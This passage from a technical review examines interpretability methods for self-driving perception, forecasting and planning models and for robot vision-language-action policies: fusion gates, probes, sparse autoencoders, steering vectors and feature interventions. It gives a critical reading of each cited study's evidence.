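The lidar weight averaged 45.7%. It was 44% for road users with fewer than 5 lidar points and 48.5% for those with more than 100. Halinkovic and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the gate adapts to the available data, but the adaptation is slight, since more than twenty times as many points raised the weight by only 4.5 percentage points.

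In this formula, the lidar weight need not match how much the model relies on lidar. *P* can amplify or remove either vector after the gate has weighted it. The old vector *q* bypasses the gate and already contains camera and lidar information from earlier layers. If the lidar data are missing, the model sets $v_L$ to zero, but the two weights still add up to 1 and the lidar weight can stay high.

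Halinkovic and colleagues also tested a version with equal weights. Its combined score for detection and path prediction was 0.487, compared with 0.505 for the learned weights, but its mean average precision (mAP, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over object classes) was slightly higher, at 62.4 out of 100 compared with 61.6. So the learned weights had only a modest effect on the results. They did not test the model without lidar, which would have measured its reliance on that sensor directly.

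Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, compared a gate with the effect of removing a sensor. Their add-on for fusion detectors, Grace-BEV, has two ways of placing image features on the bird's-eye-view grid, one guided by lidar and one that works without it. A gate coefficient α between 0 and 1 sets the share of the lidar-guided version. When they removed all lidar data, the average α fell from 0.81 only to about 0.49, so α does not directly measure how much the model relies on lidar. Zhang and colleagues also caution that α is not a calibrated estimate of lidar reliability.

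They also fixed α by hand with the lidar absent. The mAP was 31.6 at α = 0, 24.1 at α = 0.5 and 0.0 at α = 1, while the learned coefficient gave 32.8. It is hard to see why the learned coefficient, which averaged 0.49, did so much better than a fixed 0.5. It depends only on lidar features, so with no lidar data it should be the same in every scene.

### Where camera and lidar detectors disagree

Another approach compares detectors that each use one sensor, without examining the fusion network. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, 2026) ran a camera detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar detector (TransFusion-L) on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each labelled object. Their database contains about 400,000 objects from nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo. The table gives percentages for the 187,544 objects in the nuScenes validation set.

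| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| 0–10 m away | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m away | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| 30–50 m away | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m away | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

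The camera-only share for traffic cones is nearly six times that for trucks. Distance clearly matters too, since the share of objects that both detectors missed rises from 5.2% nearby to 58.3% beyond 50 metres. Cao and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an object's size, and not its distance, decides which sensor detects it. Between 10 and 30 metres, where designers usually expect lidar to be superior, the lidar alone found twice as many objects as the camera alone. Cao and colleagues stress that camera-only detections peak in this range, but the peak is small.

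Direction made a difference too. The lidar detector found 7 percentage points more objects than the camera detector in front of the car and 20 points more behind it, perhaps because the rear camera in nuScenes has a wider lens. (One planner, covered in the section on driving models' internal features, ignored its rear camera.)

To find out which properties of an object go with disagreement, Cao and colleagues trained a model made of decision trees to predict the four outcomes from distance, direction, number of lidar points, visibility, class and size. They then explained this model with Shapley values. Ordinary SHAP compares an object with all others, so it might give a pedestrian 45 metres away the hundreds of lidar points of a nearby truck, which could never happen. Cao and colleagues compare each object *j* only with objects in the same distance band *r*:

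$$\phi_k^{(r)}(j) = \sum_{S} w_S\left(\mathbb{E}_r[f \mid a_{S \cup k}] - \mathbb{E}_r[f \mid a_S]\right)$$

Here *f* is the predicted probability of the object's outcome, $a_S$ is a set of its properties that excludes property *k*, and $w_S$ are the usual Shapley weights. The average $\mathbb{E}_r$ covers only objects in band *r*.

In the band up to 10 metres, the most important property was the number of lidar points (36% of the total attribution). From 10 to 30 metres it was class (23%), from 30 to 50 metres it was size (34%), and beyond 50 metres it was distance (40%). Replacing the top three properties with their averages for the band shifted the predictions 5 to 34% more than the same test did for a method without bands. Cao and colleagues admit that this test favours their method, because the replacement values also come from the band. The attributions explain the decision trees rather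 than either detector, and the trees were weakest at predicting camera-only detections.

Park and colleagues warn that if a camera-radar model finds a car that a camera-only model misses, the radar is not necessarily the reason, because the two networks learned from different inputs.

The findings can still be useful as an input to fusion. Cao and colleagues built a reliability map that estimates, for each cell of the grid, what share of objects each detector would find there. The estimate depends on distance, direction and the local density of lidar points. They then added a small layer to four trained fusion detectors, which gives each sensor *m* a score in each cell:

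$$s_m = w_m \cdot F_m + \lambda \log S_m$$

$F_m$ are the sensor's features, $S_m$ is its reliability on the map, and the layer learns $w_m$ and λ. The layer converts the two scores into weights that add up to 1 and multiplies the features by these weights.

The mAP rose by 1.3 for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion, 0.4 for FUTR3D and 0.1 for GAFusion, though GAFusion's gain was not statistically significant. On BEVFusion, the same extra training without the map added only 0.3, and a random map lowered the mAP by 0.2, so most of the gain came from the map's content. An engineer can inspect the map before deployment and question any cell's value. But the final weight also contains the learned term $w_m \cdot F_m$, which changes with every frame, so the engineer cannot tell from the map alone how much weight a sensor will get on the road.

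### Blocked and degraded sensors

To predict how a model will behave when a sensor fails, an engineer needs to measure the effect of removing that sensor's input. Zhang and colleagues found that BEVFusion's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 66.9 to 56.2 without cameras and to 0.0 without lidar. A camera-only detector reached 32.6 on the same data, so the camera images contained useful information, but BEVFusion had learned to use them only in combination with lidar.

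Training can change how much a detector depends on each sensor. With Grace-BEV and a training schedule that randomly removed sensors, BEVFusion reached an mAP of 32.8 without lidar. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026), also trained with random removal, kept 67.3% of its mAP without lidar and 85.2% without cameras. But random removal alone may not be enough. Standard BEVFusion trained this way reached an mAP of only 12.1 without lidar, and its score with all sensors working fell to 56.1.

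Partial failures need separate tests. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) left the network unchanged and degraded its inputs. Simulated dirt on the camera lenses lowered the mAP from 68.5 to 65.7. Deleting 60% of the lidar points at random lowered it to 64.0, and deleting 90% lowered it to 50.1. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' result, losing the last tenth of the points would lower the mAP far more than losing the first nine tenths. Which points are lost also matters. The mAP dropped to 20.2 when Zhang and colleagues restricted the lidar's field of view so that whole directions had no points, which is closer to the effect of mud on one side of the lidar housing than random deletion is.

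Results for one pair of sensors do not carry over to another. Camera-lidar models depend mostly on the lidar. But in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that blurring the front camera degraded camera-radar detectors much more than removing most of the radar points. They point out that these detectors often propose objects from the image first and then keep only the radar points that match.

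After an incident with a dirty lens, LMD can split the detection made from the dirty image into camera and lidar contributions. It cannot show whether a clean lens would have changed the outcome, so an engineer who wants to know that has to run the model again on a repaired or simulated image.

Gates and reliability maps run during driving, but they have limits as warnings of a failing sensor. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the values of α for intact and badly degraded lidar overlapped substantially, so any alarm threshold would miss some failures or raise false alarms. Cao and colleagues' map would respond to a blocked lidar, because the density of points falls, but not to a blocked camera. The camera's reliability score depends on distance, direction and lidar density, which all stay the same when mud covers the lens.

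## Internal features of motion-forecasting and driving models

Heat maps and sensor contributions relate a model's output to its input. Researchers examine the model's activations to find out what happens in between, but finding information there does not show that the model uses it.

Suppose a planner's activations contain one number for the distance to a pedestrian and another for the width of the free lane, and only the second affects braking. A linear probe could estimate the pedestrian's distance perfectly, but if a researcher changed that number from 10 metres to 40, the car's braking would not change.

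Interventions can mislead too. Suppose the planner also brakes when a third number exceeds 100, but this number stays between 0 and 50 in ordinary traffic. Setting it to 200 makes the car brake, although the number has never affected braking on a real street. To learn what a model normally uses, researchers need to keep the activations within their usual range, for example by setting a number to its average.

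*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) found that small vision-language models can encode a visual detail without using it to answer correctly. The researchers rendered street scenes that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was there, and trained probes on every layer. The probes could easily detect a person or object from the middle of the image network onwards, though less easily at a distance. Sometimes a probe identified a detail correctly but the model still answered a question about it wrongly, which the researchers call a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the probe doesn't find the detail either, although the information may still exist in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

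### Control vectors for speed and direction

In *Words in Motion*, an early study of internal features, Taş and Wagner (2024) examined three motion-forecasting models, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, that predict six possible paths for a road user. They sorted movements into classes, such as low speed (under 25 km/h), moderate speed and high speed (over 50 km/h), and trained linear probes to recover the classes from the models' activations. On Waymo's forecasting dataset, the speed probe for RedMotion was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 62% for always answering "low speed".

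This result shows only that the information is present, which is unsurprising because the models receive each road user's past speed and acceleration as inputs. The probes mainly confirm that the first layers preserve this information.

To test for use, Taş and Wagner fitted control vectors, directions that they could add to the activations to change the forecast. For speed, they collected the activations of slow and fast road users at the most recent time step and subtracted one set from the other. Principal component analysis then gave the single direction that best summarised these differences. The result is a vector *V* of 128 numbers, as long as the activation vector itself. While the model runs, the software adds it to the activations $H_t$ for every past time step *t*, multiplied by a strength τ:

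$$H_t \leftarrow H_t + \tau V$$

With a negative τ, the acceleration vector made a car at an intersection slow down sharply in the forecast. In another example, the speed vector made a car go faster just before a right turn, and its predicted route changed but still followed the lanes. So the later layers evidently combined the altered movement with the map, and the model uses its internal representation of speed to make forecasts.

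Taş and Wagner used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to make the control vectors more distinct. They converted the activations into SAE features, found the main direction of difference among those features, and used the SAE's decoder to turn that direction back into 128 numbers. For speed changes of up to 50%, this raised the correlation between τ and the change in predicted speed only slightly, from 0.988 to 0.993, and with an SAE of only 16 features the correlation fell to 0.982. The SAE version has a convenient scale, since τ = −50 lowers the predicted speed by roughly 50%. It also adds almost no computation at run time, because the SAE is needed only for the fitting.

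It is less clear what the vectors represent. The vectors without an SAE were at these angles to one another:

| | Acceleration | Direction (left to right) | Road user (pedestrian to vehicle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 11.5° | 122.6° | 10.9° |
| Acceleration | | 126.8° | 6.8° |
| Direction | | | 128.7° |

The vectors for speed, acceleration and type of road user point in almost the same direction, whereas two unrelated vectors in a 128-dimensional space would normally be close to 90° apart. Taş and Wagner expected some similarity, because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But adding the speed vector to a pedestrian's activations may also make them more like a vehicle's.

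The original speed vector may have worked so well partly because it separated walking from driving. When the researchers fitted the vector only on moderate and high speeds, leaving out everything under 25 km/h and so nearly all pedestrians, the correlation fell from 0.993 to 0.355.

The direction vector also affected speed. Pushing a left-turning car further left made it accelerate, and pushing it strongly to the right made it stop. Taş and Wagner suggest that the rightward push cancelled out the car's actual left turn, so the car appeared stationary. A simpler possible explanation is the 122.6° angle between the direction and speed vectors shown in the table. At that angle, moving along the direction vector towards "right" also means moving backwards along the speed vector, by about half as much.

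They also used the speed vector to correct forecasts for slower traffic. They halved the future speeds in the Waymo data and left the past unchanged, which raised the average error of the best of the six paths to 3.27 metres. Applying the vector with τ = −50 reduced the error to 1.17 metres. But halving the speed along each predicted path could give much the same correction, so this result provides little evidence about the model's internal computation.

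### Later work on trajectory models

Speed and direction describe the road user whose path the model predicts. For safety, it matters at least as much whether the forecast depends on other road users and the road. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Makansi and colleagues, who used Shapley values and found that road layout and other road users had only a marginal influence on such forecasts. If so, a probe could detect a cyclist in a model's activations even though the model's forecast hardly depends on that cyclist.

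Motzkus and colleagues trained an SAE on a reduced version of Wayformer, at the point where the model has compressed the whole scene. Of the SAE's 49,152 features, about 27,000 were ever active. Inserting the SAE into the model moved the most likely predicted path by 26 centimetres on average, compared with the model's average error of 135 centimetres. One feature was most active in left turns, and raising it shifted forecasts to the left regardless of the scene. This confirms that the feature influences direction, but it also suggests that the edit overrode information the model would normally use, such as the layout of the road. Another feature seemed to respond to a single recorded scenario, which suggests that the SAE had partly memorised its training data.

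*Recall to Predict* (2026) describes a model that builds its forecast from a bank of stored motions, so an engineer can look up which ones it retrieved. A decoder then turns those motions into the forecast. Engineers can't inspect the decoder in the same way, so the lookup doesn't show whether the decoder uses the retrieved motions.

### From features to scores in GTRS and iPad

A planner's output controls the car, so a feature the planner uses can directly cause a crash. Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners that score candidate paths, GTRS and iPad. GTRS has a separate output for each grade, while iPad mainly predicts one overall score. They inserted the sparse autoencoder just before the scoring step, where each candidate path has its own activation vector, so the same street can produce different features for a path that brakes and one that does not.

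Researchers trained 12 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the GTRS planner and ran the planner with each one inserted. The driving score, from 0 to 1, combines progress along the route with avoiding collisions and following traffic rules.

| SAE type | Features | Active at once | Variance reproduced | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.524 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
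| TopK (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.151 |

Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that their archetypal SAE, which has to build each feature from an average of real examples, memorised scenarios. One TopK SAE reproduced 98.1% of the variance in the activations but still lowered the planner's driving score by a fifth, so the missing 1.9% contained something the planner used. The largest TopK SAE reproduced slightly less than the medium one, yet the planner drove better with it than with no SAE. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the medium one because its features corresponded more closely to the car's speed, acceleration and driving command.

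To find the features behind one decision, they used relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the chosen path and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed:

$$R_i = R\,\frac{c_i}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots}$$

Here *R* is the relevance to be divided, and $c_i$ is the contribution of feature *i*, its activation multiplied by its weight. If two features contribute 3 and −1 to an output with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 1.2 and −0.4, which add up to 0.8. To see which part of the image a single feature depends on, Motzkus and Bernhard set the relevance of all other features to zero and propagate the remaining relevance back to the camera image.

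A feature can be highly active without supporting the path a model outputs. In one scene where GTRS drove straight on, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was among the most active, because a left turn was possible there. But its relevance for the path was negative, since the markings counted against going straight. A list of the most active features would have included it without showing this negative effect.

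Relevance applies to one decision at a time. To map which features affect which grades in general, Motzkus and Bernhard built circuits, small networks of links between features and outputs. They first estimated the strength of every link with the gradient formula from this report's opening section, then tested the most promising links by activation patching. For each link, they set the feature to its average value and measured the average size of the change in the predicted grade, in either direction, over many examples. For each grade, they kept only the links that were strong relative to the strongest one. Because the average is a normal value for the feature, this test gives better evidence of how the model ordinarily uses the feature than raising it far above its usual range.

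The circuit for features that respond to a car ahead contained links to every grade. Some of these links make sense, because a car in front limits progress and can be hit. The features rightly influenced the collision grades much more strongly for candidate paths that would have hit the car. But feature 58, one of the "car ahead" features, also affected the traffic-light grade. According to Motzkus and Bernhard, cars often stop close in front of the planner's car at traffic lights, so the planner learned to treat a close lead car as a clue to the light.

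The planner therefore uses the information for the wrong purpose. This could go unnoticed as long as cars and red lights appear together. It would matter at a red light on an empty street, where the clue is missing, or behind a driver who runs the light. One could test for this by removing the lead car from images of red lights and checking whether the traffic-light grade changes.

Motzkus and Bernhard removed one input at a time from the planner iPad. Removing the rear camera did not change the features, and they measured no gradient from the prediction back to that camera. Information from the rear camera was apparently absent at this point in the network. They conclude that the training data did not require the planner to use the camera, and that other planners trained on the NAVSIM benchmark, as iPad was, may also ignore it. A car about to change lanes could then fail to respond to a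 motorcycle that only the rear camera had recorded.

### Repairing a fault or making the car timid

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to improve GTRS by switching features off. They picked feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several grades, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. They do not say what any of the three represents. With all three at zero, the results changed as follows:

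| Score | With the SAE | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The overall gain is 0.096, but about 0.03 of it only makes up for the loss from inserting the SAE, since GTRS scored 0.524 without one. Replacing the chosen SAE with the largest TopK one would have raised the score by 0.055. Motzkus and Bernhard did not report removing three random features for comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the gain depends on these three.

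The original planner left the drivable area far too often, scoring 0.746 for staying on it. In the examples Motzkus and Bernhard show, the altered planner gives up risky paths and keeps to its lane. But progress also fell by 16%. A car that covers less ground in four seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or reach another vehicle, so slower driving could raise most of these scores without correcting any fault. One could check this by making the original planner choose paths that are slower by the same amount. If its compliance rose as much, lower speed would be enough to explain the improvement from changing the three features.

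The NAVSIM benchmark is also lenient towards timid driving. As Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, the planner outputs one path for the next four seconds, and a simulated car follows it without replanning. All other road users move as they did in the recording, without reacting to the car. NAVSIM counts a collision as the planner's fault if the car hits something in front or a stopped road user. It counts a side collision as the planner's fault only if the car is across several lanes or off the drivable area. The collision score therefore does not fall if the car brakes for no reason and the vehicle behind runs into it.

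Motzkus and Bernhard call NAVSIM open-loop in their introduction but later describe the improvement as closed-loop. NAVSIM simulates the consequences of the planned path, but the planner never receives a new image that results from its own driving. Until someone tests the altered GTRS over longer drives among road users who react to it, "more cautious" describes the result better than "repaired".

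Tao and colleagues did include random comparisons in their own experiments, on driving models that both plan and predict how a scene will develop. Their SAE variant groups up to four directions into a block. They searched for edits to these blocks that would prevent 16 simulated crashes.

In one case, a model called SimWAM was about to hit a box truck. Adding a direction within a block that responds to the rear of cars slowed the approach and avoided the crash in all three runs, while adding three random directions from the same block did not. The choice of direction therefore mattered, but Tao and colleagues had fitted it on another scene specifically to slow the car down. The change was also about ten times as large as the original activations, and it worked even when applied away from the truck. The edit can make the car slow down, but it does not show how the model normally responds to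 trucks.

In another case, the researchers removed a road-related block and the car avoided a delivery truck. Removing a block comes closer to testing how the model ordinarily uses it, because the edit takes away something the model computed itself. But one of three random rotations of the block's contribution also prevented the crash. In 11 of the 16 cases, the best edit they found prevented the collision in all three runs, but it also passed every check on driving quality in only six of those. They selected the scenes from the training data and searched for an edit separately in each, so the success rate on new scenes could be much lower.

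### Route intent, traffic lights and braking

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner that is easier to study. Its inputs are images from one front camera, the car's movement over the past four seconds, and the route intent, which is an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The planner combines these inputs into one vector of 384 numbers and uses it to generate 50 candidate paths. It then chooses the path it estimates is closest to what a human driver would do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as 384 features, with 24 active at a time.

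Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tended to be active together and found four main clusters. Two matched left and right turns, and the other two matched slow and fast driving straight ahead. They had not used route intent to form the clusters, but they could recover it with 98.3% accuracy by checking which cluster was most active in a scene.

However, the route intent is one of the planner's inputs and enters the vector at the start, so the 98.3% shows that the network has kept an instruction it was given. The car's speed can be calculated from its past movement, which is also an input. The 98.3% is high in large part because most scenes were straight driving. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight on, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right. Combined with the overall figure, these imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right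 that often.

Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the features depend on the image. They combined 9,000 images with three route intents and two past movements (standing still, or driving steadily at about 21 km/h), then calculated how much of the features' variance was due to each input.

| Source of variation | Share of feature variance |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past movement | 24.0% |
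| Route intent and past movement together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The image alone accounts for 14.3% of the variance, and for about a third when its combinations with the other inputs are included, such as a junction that matters more to a car about to turn. These shares depend on the design of the test, which gave all three intents equal weight. On real roads, most driving is straight ahead, so the intent varies less and the image's share would probably be larger. A feature that rarely changes adds little variance but could still decide whether the car stops at a red light.

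To test the effect of the image directly, the researchers edited it and left the other inputs unchanged. A vision-language model examined 1,000 scenes and proposed a suitable edit for 615 of them, which an image editor then made. In 193 of these, the edit turned a green light red. In one example, the new red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and in another, an added stop sign shortened the path. These edits are good evidence that the planner as a whole can use what is in the image. Some edits failed, including one in which the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so a changed path could have had several causes.

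Gagvani and colleagues tested whether the features that respond to a red light also make the car brake. They took the features that responded most to added red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, and compared each one's response with the change in braking when they raised that feature directly. The two values were both positive or both negative in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, which means that a feature's response to the image explains about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

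The researchers take this as a sign that visually responsive features tend to have the expected effect, though they concede that some do not translate cleanly into braking. The results support the concession better than the claim, because most of the features' response to a red light had no matching effect on braking when each feature was raised alone. Several features may produce the stop together, which this test would miss.

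Raising feature 137, the strongest braking feature, increased braking in all 64 scenes where Gagvani and colleagues tried it. Yet it belongs to the cluster for fast driving straight ahead, so anyone who labelled it by its cluster would have misleadingly called it a speed feature. Part of the reason may be that a fast car has more speed to lose. For path curvature, the mismatch between when features were active and what they did was general. Features that were active on curved paths tended, if anything, to straighten the path when raised, with a correlation of −0.289.

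Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner's choice among its 50 paths. They left the planner unchanged and trained an adapter, a small additional network, to predict the error in each path's score. The average distance between the chosen path and the human driver's fell by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres from 1.40 metres. They ran two controls:

| Input to the adapter | Reduction in error |
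|---|---|
| SAE features | 3.44% |
| The original activations | 2.74% |
| Output of a new encoder, trained along with the adapter | 2.86% |

The controls show that most of the gain comes from adding the adapter. The SAE itself contributes 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or about a centimetre. In the second row, the added network extracts a better ranking from information that the planner's own scorer already receives, so the scorer must not have been making full use of it.

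All these tests were open-loop. Waymo's end-to-end dataset scores a planned path by its distance from the path the human driver took over the next five seconds and, on a hidden test set, by human ratings. Unlike in NAVSIM, no simulated car follows the planned path, so the score does not directly measure collisions.

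## Changing and monitoring single features in robot policies

A robot policy is easier to test by intervention than a driving model. Researchers can change one number inside it, let the robot act with that change for a whole rollout, and repeat this hundreds of times in simulation. Suppose a robot lifts a bowl 5 centimetres higher when a researcher doubles one feature. The feature may not represent height, because the robot might react the same way to any change of that size in its activations. Researchers therefore also change the activations by the same amount in random directions, and check what else changed in the movement. As with driving models, they need to keep the activations near their usual range.

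### Neurons named by words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted a method from language models that needs no extra training data. Each feed-forward layer of such a model adds up many fixed vectors $w_i$, each multiplied by an activation $a_i$ that depends on the input *x*:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

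Each $w_i$ belongs to one neuron, and comparing $w_i$ with the model's vocabulary shows which words that neuron makes most likely. VLAs keep this vocabulary from their language training, although they output only movements. Häon and colleagues picked neurons with top words such as "fast", "slow", "low" and "high" and clamped them, setting $a_i$ to the same value at every step whatever the input.

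The first test used OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, with 100 rollouts per setting. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones. This figure compares two interventions, so it does not show how far either departs from the unmodified policy. The effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations, so in at least one setting the effect was negligible or slightly reversed.

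Häon and colleagues then ran π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, on a real UR5 arm. They had fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin at three heights, without labelling the heights. In 10 rollouts per condition, clamping six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while clamping six random neurons at the same value made little difference. Clamping the "high" neurons also made little difference.

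The speed test gave the same one-sided result, with slower movements for "slow" and no clear change for "fast". The arm executed only the unmodified policy's movements, while the software recorded what the steered versions would have done. This open-loop test therefore doesn't show whether the arm could have finished the task at the slower speed.

The word lists are only rough labels for the neurons. One neuron in the "high" group also had "low" among its top words, and one in the "low" group had "high" and "medium". These neurons may relate to height in general.

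In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried the method on π0.5, a successor to π0, with a different arm. They instructed the robot to approach "the chips" and clamped neurons for "red" or "yellow", again with 10 rollouts per condition. The results overlapped with those from clamping random neurons, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better. In Häon and colleagues' tests, clamping had worked better than changing the instruction. Both results can be right, because selecting a target by colour is a different task from changing the height of a movement. A student reproduction by Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues on OpenVLA also changed the behaviour of a physical robot, but the method did not transfer consistently.

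This way of naming neurons also requires a vocabulary, which many control policies lack. ACT, for example, is an 80-million-parameter policy that outputs continuous arm movements and has no language backbone. Grant and colleagues could still study it with SAEs, with linear probes and by replacing activations, because these methods don't require words. For such a policy, the names have to come from what the robot does.

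### General and memorised features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) named SAE features by examining the recordings in which the features were active. They distinguished general features, which respond to the same kind of event in many scenes, from memorised ones, which respond to one episode or scene. To sort thousands of features, they trained a classifier on 30 hand-labelled examples. The classifier uses the share of episodes in which a feature is active, how often it switches on, how strongly, and for how long.

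Nearly all features were classified as memorised. In one layer of the π0.5 version trained on LIBERO's 40 tasks, only 32 of 2,044 features were general. The same layer of a version trained on DROID, a much more varied set of recordings from real robot arms, had 104 general features out of 2,046. OpenVLA had 42 out of 9,389 across five layers.

The classifier probably undercounts general features. One feature in the DROID version responded to grasping a lid, whatever the lid or scene, and was active in 116 of the 135 episodes with "lid" in the instruction. The classifier still labelled it memorised, because lids are rare in the data and the feature stayed active throughout an episode. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares VLAs with models that also predict future images, uses the same four statistics, among others, so it could also undercount general features.

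Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the activations from the tenth time step onwards. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When they raised this feature, the robot moved above the correct object and hovered there without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object. Raising it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the robot pushed the basket out of the way.

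Swann and colleagues tested each feature on three simulated tasks. They also steered 10 random SAE features per layer, in five episodes each, and this moved the hand too, most of all in the first layer of the action expert. So movement alone is weak evidence that a feature's name is right. Hovering over the correct object is stronger evidence, though a policy that merely can't grasp might also end up there. Swann and colleagues add that many features with a clear pattern of activity had little or unpredictable effect when steered.

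Pushes in the last layer of the vision-language part had exactly no effect because, as Jin and colleagues explain, the software discards that layer's output before the action expert can use it. The result therefore doesn't show robustness, and anyone looking for a feature's effect has to know where the action expert reads from.

Adding a fixed amount of a feature pushes equally hard whether or not the robot needs it. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead combine a linear probe, which they call an observer, with a controller that makes the smallest change needed. If the probe estimates a quantity as *w*·*x* + *b* and the target is *c*, the smallest change that reaches the target is

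$$x' = x + \frac{c - (w\cdot x + b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If the probe's estimate already matches the target, the controller leaves the activations unchanged. Small corrections are also less likely to push the activations outside their usual range. In simulation, π0.5 and OpenVLA kept working on their tasks while the controller steered them. The formula guarantees that the probe's estimate reaches the target, but not that the robot's movement changes.

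### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues rank SAE features without naming them by hand. They find the points where the path of the robot's hand changes, such as a grasp or a release, and group similar moments from different rollouts of a task. They then rank each feature by how closely its activity around these moments follows one of three shapes: a short peak, a step up or a step down. They subtract the average first, so a feature whose activity is constant scores zero.

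To test a feature *i*, they multiply its activation $z_i$ by a factor α and add only the resulting difference to the policy's activations *h*:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction. This edit leaves intact whatever the SAE fails to reproduce, which can matter a great deal. When the full SAE reconstruction replaced the activations at layer 16 of OpenVLA, no rollout succeeded, although the SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variance.

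The table gives LIBERO success rates, in percent, with one feature switched off at a time (α = 0). Each OpenVLA figure covers 1,000 rollouts with an altered policy, and each π0.5 figure covers 600.

| Layer | Unmodified | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
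| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

In OpenVLA, the event features mattered far more than random features or ones that were merely active. In π0.5's action expert, almost any highly ranked feature was essential, so success rates cannot show that event features play a special role. In π0.5's vision-language part, no single feature made much difference.

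Even the OpenVLA result is weak evidence of what the features mean. Jin and colleagues switched off features chosen for events in one task and measured success on that task and on another. The success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points on the first task and 17.3 on the second. They suggest that such features are involved in movements many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

As a stricter control, Jin and colleagues compared changes of equal size along different directions in the last layer of the action expert, with 200 rollouts per condition. The unmodified policy succeeded in 99.0% of rollouts. Reducing one SAE feature to 60% of its activation lowered this to 77.0%. A change of the same size lowered it to 79.5% along the best direction from principal component analysis, and to 89.0% along a random direction, the one out of 64 that best followed the events. So nearly half of the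 SAE feature's effect could come from the size of the change alone, and principal component analysis, a much simpler method, lowered success almost as much. In OpenVLA, none of these milder changes had a clear effect.

The duration of a change also matters. In 180 rollouts that had succeeded with the unmodified action expert, switching off an event feature throughout reduced the success rate to 16.7%. Switching it off only for the last 30 steps before the task was due to finish reduced the rate to 71.1%, and switching off a random feature for those steps reduced it to 91.7%. Much of the damage from long interventions may therefore come from errors that build up and put the robot in positions it rarely encountered in training.

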